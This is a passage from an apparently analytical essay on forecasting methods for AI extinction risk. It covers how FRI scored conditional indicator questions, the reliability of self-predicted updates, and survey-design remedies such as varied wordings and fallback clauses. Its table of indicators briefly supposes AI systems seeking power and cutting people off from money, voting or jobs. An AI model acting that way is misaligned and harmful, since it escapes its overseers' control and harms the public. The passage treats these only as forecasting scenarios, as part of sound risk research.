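The two measures can rank questions differently. Suppose the same forecaster considers another event that is 2.5% likely but would raise her estimate of the risk to 85%. Finding out whether it happens would also shift her estimate by 4 points on average, but the formula gives this question about 29% of the maximum score. For the same average shift, the formula gives a higher score to a rare event that would make her nearly certain.

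### Which questions scored best

The table shows average scores for some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two come from forecasting platforms.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response barely reduces the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems cut off many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
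| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it is seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Spending on AI computing is high, experts find AI very hard to align, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and well aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A machine outscores at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
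| AI passes the Turing test set out in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Superforecasters rated nine of the 13 interview questions as more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

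This comparison favours the interview questions. People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and some, such as one about AI-made films, were not meant to predict extinction. FRI also chose most of the 13 interview questions because they did well in the quick round, in which the same superforecasters took part, whereas it chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. Two of the 13 were picked at random from the bottom half of the quick round, and they scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the platform questions. So the interviews probably produced a few very informative questions and many ordinary ones.

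The scores also depend a lot on individual answers. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would cut many people off from money or voting by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. These answers scored 25% of the maximum, although this person expected their estimate to move by only a tenth of a percentage point on average. Without them, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions' ninefold advantage would fall to about sixfold.

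Two months earlier, in the quick round, the same person's answers to that question had scored 1.8%, even though the wording was the same. This person's score on a question about whether extinction-level pathogens were feasible fell from 43% to 1.2% after FRI finished writing the question's resolution rules. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick and considered scores was 0.03. For later questions it was 0.99, but probably mostly because one question was rated very highly in both rounds, since the correlations for low-scoring questions were between 0.1 and 0.4. So the rankings are sensitive to wording and the time allowed, the kinds of effect that better questions are supposed to avoid.

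The filter didn't work well for the experts either. For questions about 2030, the choices FRI's stand-ins made on the experts' behalf correlated strongly and negatively with the experts' own ratings. One of the two questions picked at random, about AI buying goods without human involvement, came second in the experts' 2030 ratings. Some of the 62 questions FRI left out may have been better than those it kept.

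### Whether people can predict their own updates

VOI also assumes that people know how they would react to events that haven't happened. McCaslin and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on whether conditional forecasts are accurate. Many of the superforecasters' first answers were incoherent. For example, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 5% chance if the event happens has contradicted herself, because the last two numbers imply at least a 2.5% chance of extinction. FRI's survey form flagged such answers and prompted forecasters to correct them, which made the numbers consistent but not necessarily accurate.

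People may be wrong about the direction in which they would update. The experts judged extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems cut people off from money or voting than if they didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) summary asked why, since such a shock could push governments and companies to take the danger seriously. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the worried participants put the risk below their starting forecast after thinking for an hour about two deadly AI events. FRI has proposed asking the same respondents for new estimates after the 2030 questions resolve, which would test directly whether they update as they predicted.

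Working through the tree may also change the estimates. Early in 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four indicators, and their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% the previous July. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues say the increase could be due to events in the intervening months or to the exercise itself. Support theory predicts that the exercise would raise estimates.

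The experts found the questions about 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those about 2030 (5.9% against 0.63% of the maximum), a gap that is probably not due to chance (p = 0.043). The superforecasters saw little difference. If the experts are right, the trade-off between rigour and relevance comes from the risk itself, and better interviews will not remove it. This fits the idea that the two sides agree about the near future because their disagreement is about what happens much later.

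McCaslin and colleagues also calculate a "value of discrimination", which measures how much a question is expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. It is the right measure for the problem the XPT ran into, but questions that score highly on it are hard to find, as FRI learned from its adversarial collaboration.

Any ranking also depends on the final question, which in this case counted only extinction. An event that led to AI permanently ruling over billions of people would score zero unless it also changed the risk of extinction.

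### Cheaper remedies

The method took 24 interviews, months of question writing and, for the superforecasters, more than four hours of forecasting just on the questions that came from the interviews. McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter interviews that each lead to only one or two questions, and using language models or paid crowds to write and filter the questions.

Researchers could randomly assign respondents to different wordings of a question. This method has the best evidence behind it, since AI Impacts used it to discover that asking about occupations instead of tasks changed its forecasts by decades. Each respondent sees only one version, so the survey takes no longer to complete. The drawback is that the estimated difference between two halves of a sample is twice as uncertain as the average for the whole sample. This is manageable with 2,778 respondents, but a comparison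 between two groups of four superforecasters could detect only a very large effect.

Once researchers have asked a question in several wordings, they can report the range of answers, such as ESPAI's 2047 and 2116, without taking more of respondents' time. They should also report how much a result depends on one person. If FRI had reported the result for its second-ranked question as "3.55%, or about 0.5% without one respondent", readers would have had reason to be wary of that question.

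FRI's experiment with college graduates suggests that it is worth collecting answers both as percentages and as odds for any risk that might be far below 1%. Giving one half of the sample percentages and the other half odds adds no time. Asking everyone for both might add a minute per question, and people would probably convert their first answer instead of thinking again.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris suggest asking for comparisons instead, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A reader of their post suggested having people first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrow it down. These formats may still distort answers, since people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then overestimate their probability.

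The answer scale should matter less for ranking indicators than for estimating the risk. Suppose the forecaster with the 5% estimate had answered in odds, and all her estimates of extinction had been a thousand times lower. The score of her 20% indicator would drop from about 10% of the maximum to about 3.5%, but the ranking of her questions would hardly change.

Asking several questions about the same concern protects against the failure of any one indicator. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, about half of the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered real-world effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and loss of human control. Someone who doubts that benchmarks matter can look at the other half. The superforecasters' answers about combinations of events also suggest that a bundle can move opinions much more than one event can. They expected to be about 11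 times as worried about extinction if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times as worried if none did. But nobody has shown that a bundle predicts a long-run outcome better than its best single question.

Bundles also take the most time. If respondents only forecast the indicators, each indicator adds one answer. If they also give the risk under every combination, each new event doubles the number of scenarios, so four events make 16 scenarios and five make 32, and respondents must give two probabilities for each. Two tree questions at 20 minutes each would take nearly all of the 44 minutes that the median expert spent on LEAP's first survey, and titotal's proposal to separate beliefs from expected votes would also lengthen the survey. In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a team member said that FRI tends to run risk questions as separate projects,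 with people who know the subject well, but would include some in later waves.

A fallback clause states how a question will be settled if its benchmark, judge or organisation disappears. The evidence for including one comes from questions that failed without it, such as the forecast nobody could score after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework. No experiment has compared forecasts with and without a clause. Respondents can read a short clause in a few seconds. The one in FRI's question about Carlsmith, for example, passes the judgement to a panel if he is unavailable.

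A clause covering the retirement of a test has to keep the question open, because cancelling the question can distort the forecast. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a model will score above 90% on some test if progress is fast but not if it is slow. If progress is fast, there is a 60% chance that the test's makers will retire it for being too easy before the question can be settled. If progress is slow, they will keep it. Under a rule that cancels the question when the test is retired, the question resolves "yes" in 20 of every 100 cases and "no" in 50, and is cancelled in the other 30. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore answer 29% (20 out of 70), although she thinks the chance of fast progress is 50%. Naming a successor test in advance avoids most of this distortion, provided the new test is about as hard.
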